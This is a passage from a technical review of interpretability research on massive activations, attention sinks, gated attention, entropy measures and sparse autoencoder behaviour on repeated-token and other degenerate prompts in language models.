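Most of the evidence on massive activations and attention sinks comes from models built much like Llama 2, where both appear at the same tokens. In a trained model of this kind, the sinks can depend on the massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The token's vector then stayed at most about twice as long as those of other tokens, and the sink rate fell from at least 0.85 to zero.

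A model that never develops massive activations in training can still learn to form attention sinks, and other training choices produce massive activations with few sinks. A stress test that checks for only one of the two may therefore work on Llama but fail on a model with a different design.

### Training models with one and not the other

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, varying one choice at a time, and measured the results on ordinary web text. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the step count and batch size in their appendix multiply to only 10 billion. Their sink rate includes sinks at any token in the first half of the input, not just at the first token.

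| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each channel, set by the token's current state | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
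| Gate on each channel, same for every input | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| No training loss on roughly the first 1,000 positions | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The extra normalisation rescales each block's output before it joins the residual stream. With 4,096 channels, no channel of that output can exceed 64 times its learned scale, so a single block can't easily write a value in the thousands. This fits the gradual build-up in Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar normalisation step.

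DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a huge value in one channel no longer shrinks the others. This removes the near-constant vector that makes massive activations useful for forming a sink. The model still used its first token as a sink, but Sun and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

Ordinary training settings also change these numbers, so small differences in the table mean little. Doubling the training tokens raised the baseline's sink rate to 63.3% and cut its largest activation to 1,848. Switching off weight decay raised that activation to 12,275. Longer training alone can therefore raise the sink rate as much as DynamicTanh does, but no change of training settings brought the baseline's largest activation below 1,447, which is still higher than DynamicTanh's.

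The last row has the opposite pattern, with an activation ten times the baseline's and far fewer sinks. Part of the drop in sinks may come from the test itself, because Sun and colleagues measured sink rates on 64-token inputs, and this model was never trained to predict tokens at such early positions.

Extreme activations and attention sinks can form without an amplifying feed-forward block. A model with only attention blocks still reached a largest activation of 637 and a sink rate of 73.9%, but its extreme values accumulated over several layers. A search for sink neurons would find none in that model because it has no feed-forward neurons.

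The size of each attention head also matters. In the first pair of columns below, the model always has 32 heads, so smaller heads reduce its total attention capacity. In the second pair, the model has more heads when each one is smaller, which keeps the total at 4,096 channels.

| Channels per head | Largest activation, 32 heads | Sink rate, 32 heads | Largest activation, fixed total | Sink rate, fixed total |
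|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 291 | 4.1% | 1,205 | 11.0% |
| 16 | 315 | 9.8% | 1,750 | 30.8% |
| 32 | 829 | 27.9% | 1,916 | 41.1% |
| 64 | 2,112 | 37.7% | 2,523 | 44.1% |
| 128 | 3,818 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| 256 | not tested | not tested | 3,429 | 52.1% |

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions a head has for its keys. A sink needs a key that points away from the keys of ordinary tokens, and eight dimensions leave little room for one. The second pair of columns supports this explanation, because the sink rate still rises with head dimension when total capacity stays the same.

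### Gates that do the work of a sink

An ordinary head can stay quiet only by attending to a sink, but a gate gives it another way. If $o_i$ is a head's weighted average of value vectors at position $i$ and $x_i$ is the token's normalised vector, the gated output is

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g)$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. A gate near zero silences the head wherever its attention goes.

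Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. The gate lowered the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Sun and colleagues report a single maximum for each model, so the two sets of activation figures aren't comparable.

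The gate has to depend on the token doing the attending. When Qiu and colleagues put the gate on the value vectors instead, activations fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention. A gate in that position can scale down an earlier token's value vector, but it can't turn off a head for one later token and leave it on for another. They conclude that sinks don't need massive activations. They also write that this gate did not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of about a third.

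A gate must also be able to close, or the sink remains. When gate values were restricted to between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1% of attention and the activations stayed at 892. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit in their own models, where the sink rate was still 31.2% when all of a token's heads shared one gate. These results support the view that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate, and that each head needs its own gate.

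Designers can also change the residual stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a small pilot study, replaced the running sum over layers with a weighted average of earlier block outputs. The mean largest activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. Part of the fall follows from the averaging, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The starting value was also below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation.

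### Released models

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and the newer Qwen3.5 family use gated attention. Both are hybrids in which most layers use *linear attention*. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens instead of attending to each one. In Qwen3.5, three linear layers come before each gated layer of ordinary attention.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined 12 released hybrid models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. Massive activations tended to peak just before each layer of ordinary attention. In small hybrids they trained themselves, adding gates to those layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. Qwen3.5 already has such gates and shows the same pattern.

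The number of ordinary attention layers determines how far the activation falls between peaks. In one 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid, the activation between peaks stayed at about 18% of the peak value when one layer in 12 used ordinary attention, and 78% when one in three did. Testing a single middle layer works in Llama 2, but in a hybrid that layer could easily fall between peaks. The token with the largest activation also changes more often from layer to layer. Su and colleagues therefore identified the sink token by the attention it received and followed it through all the layers.

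These models still depend on the peaks. Setting the first token's four largest entries to zero before each ordinary attention layer cut the average accuracy of six small hybrids on ten tests from 51.6% to 29.4%.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models take a different approach. Each head has a learned number $b$ that competes with the tokens for attention but has no value vector. With $s_{ij}$ for the score between positions $i$ and $j$, the weights become

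$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, so a head can add almost nothing to the output without a sink token. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations and sinks at the first token of gpt-oss, mainly in the middle layers. They suggest that the model still needs these to add a constant vector to its heads' outputs, because a number without a value vector can't supply one. The sinks appear in some layers but not others, probably because some layers can attend only to nearby tokens.

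DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink parameter, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in that model. A model designed not to need sinks may still have them, so researchers need to measure each model's attention on ordinary text before they interpret its behavior on a degenerate prompt.

### What should happen to a repeated run without outliers

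A long run of one repeated token converges towards the state of a lone token whether or not the model has massive activations, because the proof relies only on averaging, bounded attention scores and continuity.

Most of the changes above leave the argument intact. DynamicTanh and the extra normalisation act on each position separately and treat identical vectors identically. The same is true of a gate. In a pure run with rotary positions, every copy has the same normalised vector $x$ and value vector $v$, so every copy's gated output is

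$$v\odot\sigma(xW_g)$$

The token alone gives the same output. A gated model built only from such layers should therefore process all copies in a pure run the same way, even if none of them has an extreme activation.

A learned sink number changes the result. Suppose a pure run has the same score $s$ for every pair of tokens. The attention output at copy $t$ is then

$$\frac{t}{t+e^{\,b-s}}\,v$$

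If $b$ is 2 points above $s$, the first copy's output is 12% of $v$ and the hundredth copy's is 93%. The copies are no longer identical, and a long run approaches a state that the lone token doesn't have. The difference between copies is small in heads where $b$ is well below the scores. Since each head has its own $b$, the combined output of all heads can change direction as well as length.

Linear attention has a similar complication. A simple version multiplies its summary by a constant $\gamma<1$ at each step and then adds the new token's key and value. If the prefix leaves a summary $S_0$, the output after $n$ copies with query $q$, key $k$ and value $v$ is

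$$\gamma^n qS_0+\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}(q\cdot k)\,v$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the prefix's part shrinks to 0.5% of its original size after 50 copies, much faster than under evenly spread attention. But the copies' part approaches ten times the lone token's output. Normalising the output would remove this difference. Qwen3.5's linear layers update their summary in a more complicated way, so the formula describes that model only roughly.

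Nobody appears to have published a test of repeated-token runs on gated models or on models with learned sink numbers. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as designs that show the importance of reducing sinks and massive activations, but they ran their experiments on five conventional models. Su and colleagues used ordinary prose, scientific papers, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

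If the argument is right, the usual measurements could miss the convergence in these models. A model with DynamicTanh should still lose its first-token sink in a pure run, as Llama 2 does, but measuring the lengths of its vectors would reveal little. A fall to zero would also be hard to notice in a gated model with a sink rate of about 5% on ordinary text.

Researchers could instead compare the last copy's vector with the vector of the same token on its own. This comparison would be more informative in a gated model than in the middle layers of Llama 2, where nearly all tokens with massive activations have the same normalised vector anyway. For gpt-oss and the hybrids, they should also compare the last copy with one slightly earlier in the run, because the copies may settle into a different state from the lone token's.

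Testing a gated model could also help explain divergence, in which a model stops repeating a token. If this happens because the last copy of the token has come to resemble a lone word, the gate shouldn't prevent it. If it requires extreme activations, a gated model should keep repeating for longer. Qiu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the gate on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Comparing these models would be more informative than comparing Qwen3-Next with Llama 2, which differ in many other ways.

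## What attention, norm and entropy measurements report

Most of the evidence on degenerate prompts comes from three measurements: the attention a token receives, the norm (length) of its residual stream vector, and the entropy of the whole prompt's vectors, which measures how evenly they spread over directions. On a run of repeated tokens, the attention can drop to zero while the norm rises at every position, and the entropy can be almost the same as for ordinary text.

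### The sink rate on three kinds of input

To compute the sink rate, Gu and colleagues first average the attention that each head gives to the first token. In an input of $T$ tokens, with $\alpha_{i1}$ for the weight that position $i$ puts on the first token, this average is

$$\bar\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}$$

A head counts towards the sink rate if its average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For a token at a later position $k$, the average covers only positions $k$ to $T$, since earlier tokens can't attend to it.

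Gu and colleagues found no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but less sensitive to input length than higher thresholds. They compared only inputs of the same length, usually 64 tokens. Their results for the three kinds of input are below.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
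| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sink rates of zero are far outside the normal range. Gu and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of ordinary text, and the kind of text hardly affected the sink rate. GPT-2 XL keeps most of its sink when a prompt repeats one token because its learned position embeddings make the first copy different from the others.

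Random tokens are much harder to recognise because they lower the rate by only 2.4 points in Llama 2 7B. Chat training alone lowered Mistral's rate on natural text by 9 points, so a researcher can't attribute a small drop to the input without holding the model fixed.

Part of Mistral's drop from 97.5% to zero could come from the BOS token rather than from repetition. The later version of Mistral 7B that Kiya and colleagues tested almost loses its sink on natural text without a BOS token, so the 97.5% appears to have been measured with one. A rate of exactly zero is what one would expect if the repeated tokens had no BOS token before them. However, the two versions of the model may simply differ.

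Papers also calculate "sink rate" differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide by $T$ at every position, which gives the first token the same score as Gu and colleagues' method but gives later tokens lower scores. If a head's average attention to the token at position 16 of 64 is 0.35 by Gu and colleagues' method, it is 0.27 by the other, so at a threshold of 0.3 the head counts toward the sink rate only under the first method.

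### Why the sink rate falls while the norms rise

Tokens share a fixed amount of attention, but they can all have large norms at once. In a pure run of one repeated token, every copy has the same massive activations and becomes sink-like. No copy has an advantage in drawing attention, so the sink rate at the first token falls to zero.

Repetition activated the sink mechanism everywhere, though someone who looked only at the sink rate might conclude that repetition had disabled it.

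The effect begins with just two sinks, as when Kiya and colleagues forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The table shows sink rates in Llama 2 7B at two thresholds.

| Position and condition | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First token, normal | 93% | 88% |
| First token, with a second sink at position 16 | 92% | 54% |
| Position 16, forced to attend to itself | 84% | 1% |

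At a threshold of 0.3, the text appears to have two strong sinks. At 0.5, the new one almost disappears and the old one looks much weaker, because no query can give more than half of its attention to more than one token. Similarly, four equally strong sinks in a long text would each receive at most a quarter of the attention, so none would reach a threshold of 0.3.

Norm ratios can mislead in a similar way. Dividing the first token's norm by the average norm of the others gives a large number for ordinary text, but exactly 1 for a run of one repeated token with nothing before it, even if every vector is very large. Reporting absolute norms avoids this problem.

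The usual definition of a massive activation, which compares each value with the median, also still works when every token has extreme values, because they hardly change the median. In Llama 2 7B, 64 tokens have 262,144 values at each layer, and only 128 of these would be extreme if every token had extreme values in the two spike channels.

### High attention on repeated tokens

In attention maps by Yona and colleagues, copies of "the" drew about as much attention as a normal first token. This is compatible with a sink rate of zero, despite the apparent contradiction, mainly because the two findings describe different things.

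Their runs of repeated tokens followed a BOS token and a short prefix, so a sink rate at position 1 would have measured attention to the BOS token, not to the copies. In the runs that produced the zeros, the first token was a copy.

An attention map also shows the weight for each pair of tokens, while the sink rate averages over all later queries. If every copy in a head gave 90% of its attention to itself and divided the rest evenly among earlier copies, the map would have a bright spot at every copy. But in a 64-token run, the first copy's average would be only about 0.02, because the other 63 queries put most of their attention elsewhere.

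Finally, the copies can receive a lot of attention as a group without any one of them receiving much. If the last query puts 90% of its attention on 500 copies and spreads it evenly, each copy gets 0.18%. No query can give more than 30% to more than three tokens, so hundreds of copies can't all be strong sinks for the same query. The maps can show that attention shifts from the prefix to the run, which a sink rate at one position can't measure.

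A researcher could compare the two kinds of experiment directly by adding up the attention each query gives to the entire run. This sum is always 1 when nothing precedes the run, and when there is a prefix, it shows how much attention the instruction still receives.

### Thresholds and short runs

Even a head with no preference at all can pass the threshold if the input is short enough. Under uniform attention, position $i$ gives the first token a weight of $1/i$, so the first token's average is

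$$\bar\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$$

Under uniform causal attention, the average attention to the first token is 0.074 for a run of 64 tokens and 0.211 for a run of 16. The 16-token run therefore has a sink rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.2 and 0% at 0.3, even though the model and input are the same.

Kiya and colleagues' measurements of 16-token inputs come close to this. Some inputs repeated one token throughout, and others began with a different token and then repeated one.

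| Model | Pure run, 0.2 | Pure run, 0.3 | Different first token, 0.2 | Different first token, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.3% | 0.4% | 93.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 90.9% | 0.6% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| Pythia 1B | 78.3% | 0.7% | 83.7% | 62.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 66.8% |

In Llama 2 7B, the two inputs look the same at a threshold of 0.2 but separate almost completely at 0.3. In the pure-run columns, about 96% of the model's heads had an average between 0.2 and 0.3, close to the 0.211 of uniform attention. This is expected if no copy has an advantage, though other attention patterns can have the same average.

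The artefact disappears quickly as the run gets longer. With 32 tokens, uniform attention gives the first token an average weight of 0.127. At a threshold of 0.2, the measured rates for pure runs of this length were at most 0.3% in all five models. With 64 tokens or more, the rates were zero at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

A threshold of 0.3 is also unreliable for very short inputs. Uniform attention exceeds it in any input of nine tokens or fewer, so a test with "the" repeated eight times could appear to show a perfect sink where there is none.

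Longer inputs have a different problem, because the same threshold becomes stricter. A threshold of 0.3 is 1.4 times the uniform average for 16 tokens, 4 times for 64 and about 12.5 times for 256. Kiya and colleagues recommend a measure that takes length into account. A simple option is to subtract the uniform average from the measured one and divide by the largest possible difference:

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_1-u_T}{1-u_T},\qquad u_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$$

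This gives 0 for uniform attention and 1 for a head that attends only to the first token, regardless of input length. But it doesn't correct for competition between sinks, so a pure run would still score near zero.

### Matrix-based entropy

The sink rate describes one token at a time. *Matrix-based entropy* describes all of a prompt's token vectors together, by measuring how evenly they spread over directions. Stack the vectors at one layer into a matrix $X$ with one row per token, and let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be its singular values. The share of the total squared length along the $j$-th direction is $p_j$, and the entropy is

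$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_m\sigma_m^2}$$

If all the vectors lie along one line, $p_1=1$ and the entropy is zero. If 64 vectors of equal length are perpendicular to each other, the entropy is $\ln 64\approx4.16$ nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a rough number of directions in use, from 1 in the first case to 64 in the second. Unlike intrinsic dimension, this entropy weights each token by its squared length, so very long vectors have a large influence.

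Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured this entropy in Pythia 410M as they made ordinary Wikipedia prompts more and more degenerate. More repetition lowered the entropy sharply in the middle layers. Random tokens raised it, mostly in the first few layers, while deeper layers changed less. Longer prompts also had higher entropy. They report only trends, without exact values.

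According to *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same tests, the repetition test started with 1,000 prompts and replaced each token, with probability $p$, with one fixed token from the same prompt. In the paper's example with $p=0.5$, the word "Mint" repeatedly interrupts a sentence about gold dollars. An appendix instead describes each replacement as a random token from the prompt. With $p=1$, the first procedure would produce a repeated-token run, while the second would produce a random mix of the prompt's tokens. The printed examples fit the first description.

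Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the model recognises repetitive patterns and discards the redundancy. But repetition lowers the entropy before the model has done anything. Pythia uses rotary positions, so all copies of a token start as the same vector. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the $T$ tokens are copies of one token, and that all the different starting vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The entropy before the first layer is then

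$$H=-q\ln q+(1-q)\ln T$$

For 64 tokens, replacing half with copies of one token reduces the entropy of the starting vectors from 4.16 to 2.43, and replacing 90% reduces it to about 0.51. To show that the model compresses repetition, researchers would have to show that entropy drops more in the middle layers than it already has in the starting vectors. The drop may also involve massive activations at the copies, but researchers can't tell that from the entropy alone.

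Part of the increase with random tokens may occur because uniform draws from the vocabulary contain hardly any duplicates, whereas ordinary text repeats common words and punctuation, so some of its starting vectors are identical. The increase was largest in the first layers, as we would expect if this were a cause.

In the length test, which used random tokens, entropy grew more slowly as the prompts got longer. Skean and colleagues suggest that each additional token adds less new information. Some slowing is unavoidable, because the maximum entropy grows only with the logarithm of the length. Going from 64 to 512 tokens raises the maximum from 4.16 to 6.24, even if every new token is perpendicular to all the others.

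The earlier paper also measured entropy on random 512-token prompts during Pythia's training. At first, entropy was about the same in every layer. As training went on, it fell progressively near the final layers. The random tokens had no structure to compress, so the low entropy there comes from what the model learned.

### How one long vector lowers the entropy

In many transformers, the entropy of ordinary text also drops in the middle layers and recovers near the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that a single massive activation is enough to cause this. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and the vector $x_i$ of another token, and define

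$$a=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

This number lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The theorem states that

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+aR$$

This holds because $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that the rows can have along any one direction. Along $x_0$, the first row contributes $M$ and the others together contribute $aR$, so $\sigma_1^2 \geq M + aR$.

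Dividing by the total squared length $M+R$ gives a lower bound on the first direction's share:

$$p_1\ge p=\frac{M+aR}{M+R}$$

The entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. If there are $r$ directions in total, this gives

$$H(X)\le-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

For example, if the first of 64 tokens has a vector of length 1,000 and the other 63 have vectors of length 10, then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 6,300. Even if the other vectors are all perpendicular to the first, $p$ is 0.994 and the entropy can't exceed about 0.06 nats, out of a possible 4.16.

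The 63 ordinary vectors may still point in 63 different directions, but together they make up only 0.6% of the total squared length. A low reading therefore doesn't show that the model has compressed the content of those tokens.

The bound also depends on prompt length. With the same long vector and 999 ordinary ones, it rises to about 0.93 nats, out of a possible 6.91. Two prompts with identical massive activations can have quite different entropies just because one is longer.

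Measurements support this explanation well. Across six models and 7,500 school mathematics problems, entropy fell in the same layers where the BOS token's norm jumped, and the two changes had a correlation of -0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the upper bound almost matched the measured entropy, so the long first vector accounted for nearly all of the drop there.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested whether massive activations cause the drop in entropy. When they prevented the BOS token's massive activation in Llama 3 8B, the attention sinks disappeared and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing just one stage restored only part of the entropy.

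The unit of these values isn't entirely clear. The text gives them in bits, but other plots of the same measure are labelled "normalized", which would mean a fraction of the maximum. The values make more sense as fractions. A 64-token maths problem could have up to 6 bits of entropy, so 0.5 bits would still be extremely low, and removing the massive activation would have restored very little. As a fraction, 0.02 is also close to the 0.015 in the example above.

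### One low reading, two causes

A repeated-token run with nothing before it also has zero entropy, but here it is because all the rows are identical and so lie along one direction, whatever their length. In the theorem's terms, $a=1$, so $p=1$ even if $M$ is no larger than any other row's squared length. A model with no massive activations would give the same result.

Dropping the first token separates the two causes. In the example with one long vector, the 63 ordinary vectors that remain can have an entropy as high as 4.14, while the 63 identical vectors that remain in the run still have an entropy of zero. Ordinary text won't reach the maximum because real token vectors aren't perpendicular. The experiment on Llama 3 8B suggests that its entropy is closer to half the maximum.

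The table shows the expected measurements in the middle layers of a model like Llama 2 7B. The first two columns of results mostly follow published measurements, and the entropies come from the calculations above.

| Input | Sink rate at first token | Tokens with extreme norms | Entropy | Entropy without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | High | Usually the first | Near zero | Much higher |
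| Random tokens | High | Usually the first | Near zero | Much higher |
| Repeated-token run, nothing before it | Zero | All | Zero | Zero |
| Lone BOS token | 100% by definition | The only one | Zero by definition | No vectors left |

None of these measurements reliably distinguishes random tokens from ordinary text. For a lone BOS token, only the norm is informative, because a single vector always has zero entropy.

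Dropping the first token can fail if the text contains another massive activation, for example at a full stop or line break. If that token's vector is as long as the first token's, it dominates the remaining vectors in the same way, and the entropy stays near 0.06. Researchers could drop every token with a massive activation, or rescale all the vectors to the same length before computing the entropy. Rescaling removes the effect of one or two long vectors, but the entropy of a run of repeated tokens stays at zero because its vectors are still identical.

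Measuring entropy before the first layer also helps distinguish a pure run of one repeated token from ordinary text. In a model with rotary positions, the run's entropy starts at zero and stays there through every layer. Ordinary text starts with vectors pointing in many directions, and its entropy falls only once a massive activation appears. This check would work less well in GPT-2, because its learned position embeddings make the copies differ before the first layer.

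If a BOS token comes before the run, excluding it from the entropy calculation leaves only the copies, whose vectors are similar but not identical. Their entropy should be low and should fall further towards the end of a long run, as the prefix loses influence. The norms then show whether the copies have developed massive activations of their own, which the entropy can't show.

Even for ordinary prompts, the distribution of entropy can have two separate peaks. In the 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues found this in the middle layers of transformers that processed prompts from a medical chatbot. Prompt length, difficulty and overlap with the training data didn't explain the two peaks.

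One possible cause of the two groups is that the medical prompts differ in how many of their line breaks or punctuation marks develop massive activations. This could separate the prompts even if they didn't differ in meaning. In the 64-token example, adding a second vector of length 1,000 in the same direction would roughly halve the bound on the entropy, from 0.064 to 0.034. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the extremely long vectors in each prompt and comparing the two groups.

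## What feature dictionaries, lenses and probes report

Sink rates, norms and entropies are computed directly from a model's activations. Feature dictionaries, tuned lenses and probes have their own parameters, which researchers fit to activations from ordinary text. Their output on a degenerate prompt therefore depends on whether the fitting data included anything similar. In a Llama-style model, the copies in a long run of one repeated token end up in nearly the same state as a first token, so the output depends heavily on how researchers handled first tokens in the fitting data.

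### What the dictionaries learned from

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a *feature*, and $f_j(x)\ge0$ measures how strongly it fires. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping nearly all the $f_j$ at zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts where it fires.

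The training data of many widely used dictionaries contained no start (BOS) tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, excluded activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also left out BOS and padding. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start tokens too, while Qwen Scope drops activations with extreme norms but doesn't state the cutoff.

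Other researchers rescale each vector. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) scaled every GPT-2 activation to the same length, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) subtracted each vector's mean and divided by its standard deviation. These dictionaries never receive a vector with an extreme norm, but the rescaled vector of a token with massive activations still consists almost entirely of its spike channels. *Gemma Scope* instead multiplied all its inputs by one constant, later folded into the weights, which leaves the relative sizes of different tokens' vectors unchanged.

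None of these dictionaries seems to have a published test on long runs of a repeated token, random tokens or an empty context. The table gives predictions for a Llama-style model.

| First tokens in training | Repeated-token run, nothing before it | Random-token prompt | Lone BOS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Large error at every copy | Large error at the first token only | Large error |
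| Kept at full size | Small error, same features at every copy | Those features at the first token only | Small error, nearly the same features as in the run |
| Kept but rescaled | Same features at every copy | Those features at the first token only | Nearly the same features as in the run |

### Errors on tokens that training left out

The evidence for the first row comes from ordinary Wikipedia text. Delisle and Tan trained some dictionaries on all tokens and others only on tokens with norms up to ten times the median. They measured the fraction of variance across all tokens that each dictionary failed to explain. A perfect reconstruction would score 0, and always returning the average vector would score 1. They also put the reconstructions back into the model and measured its prediction loss.

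| Model | Unexplained variance, all tokens in training | Unexplained variance, high norms left out | Loss, all tokens in training | Loss, high norms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.004 | 3.53 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.009 | 0.08 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0004 | 0.32 | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

On tokens below the norm cutoff, dictionaries trained with and without high-norm tokens were about equally accurate in every model except Qwen2.5 7B, where leaving those tokens out made the dictionary somewhat worse. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from a few tokens. An input vector with 100 times the usual norm makes features activate roughly 100 times more strongly, and the features' directions were learned for quite different vectors.

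Qwen Scope has the same problem. At layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, its unexplained variance was 1.02 on all tokens, but 0.24 after Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms. The texts were 128 tokens long, so they removed about one token per text, presumably the first. These tokens contribute nearly all the variance, so the value of 1.02 means that the dictionary reconstructed them no better than a constant average vector would.

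In a repeated-token run, errors of this size should appear at every copy, but the usual score, which divides the squared error by the variance of the vectors, can't measure them. If nothing comes before the run, all the vectors are identical, so their variance is zero and the score is undefined. Researchers could divide by the vector's squared length instead.

Gemma 2 2B may be an exception. A single direction accounted for 77% of the variance in its activations with a BOS token, but only 9% without one. A run of "the" with no BOS token might therefore not produce massive activations in this model, and Gemma Scope might reconstruct the run's activations fairly well.

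The result was different again in Llama 3.1 8B, where leaving out the first position reduced the leading direction's share from 97% to 3% with a BOS token, but only from 98% to 91% without one. Without a BOS token, some later tokens must also have had extreme values, so dropping the first position is not enough to keep such tokens out of a dictionary's training data.

### The same features at every copy

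A dictionary trained on all tokens reconstructs first tokens well, but the features it uses for them are hard to interpret. If $w_1$ is the leading direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained fraction $U$ splits into

$$U=w_1U_1+(1-w_1)U_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, $w_1$ is about 0.999 and $U_1$ is close to zero. Delisle and Tan's dictionary left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but still explained 99.96% of the total variance.

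The dictionary can also build the leading direction $v$ in many ways. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to $v$ and two features, $d_1=(v+u)/\sqrt2$ and $d_2=(v-u)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$a\,v=\frac{a}{\sqrt2}\,d_1+\frac{a}{\sqrt2}\,d_2$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so this pair has the same effect as one feature along $v$. A training objective that limits only the number of active features does not favor either solution. On tokens with massive activations, the standard dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B used about 63 of their 64 permitted features for directions at least slightly aligned with $v$.

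In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 dictionary features fired almost exclusively at the BOS token, and only 3% of them reappeared when the dictionary was retrained from a different random start. A long run of one repeated word should activate much the same features at every copy, whatever the word, leaving few active features to represent the word itself. A second dictionary that differed only in its random start would probably give a different list of features for the same run. Even a dictionary with random weights returns features for any input, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) included such dictionaries as controls.

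A penalty on firing strength can prevent this instability, because it favours a single aligned feature, which needs a firing strength of $a$, over the pair above, which needs a total of $\sqrt2\,a$. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred across training runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the leading direction before training and adding it back afterwards also made these features far more reproducible.

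### Features that make a model repeat itself

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for features that cause repetitive answers. Using published feature dictionaries for three models, they strengthened one feature at a time while the model answered questions. They called it a repetition feature if the answer's repeat score, which measures how much its words recur, reached 0.4.

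They then changed all the repetition features in a layer together. The scores below are for questions that ask for long lists.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features nearly switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

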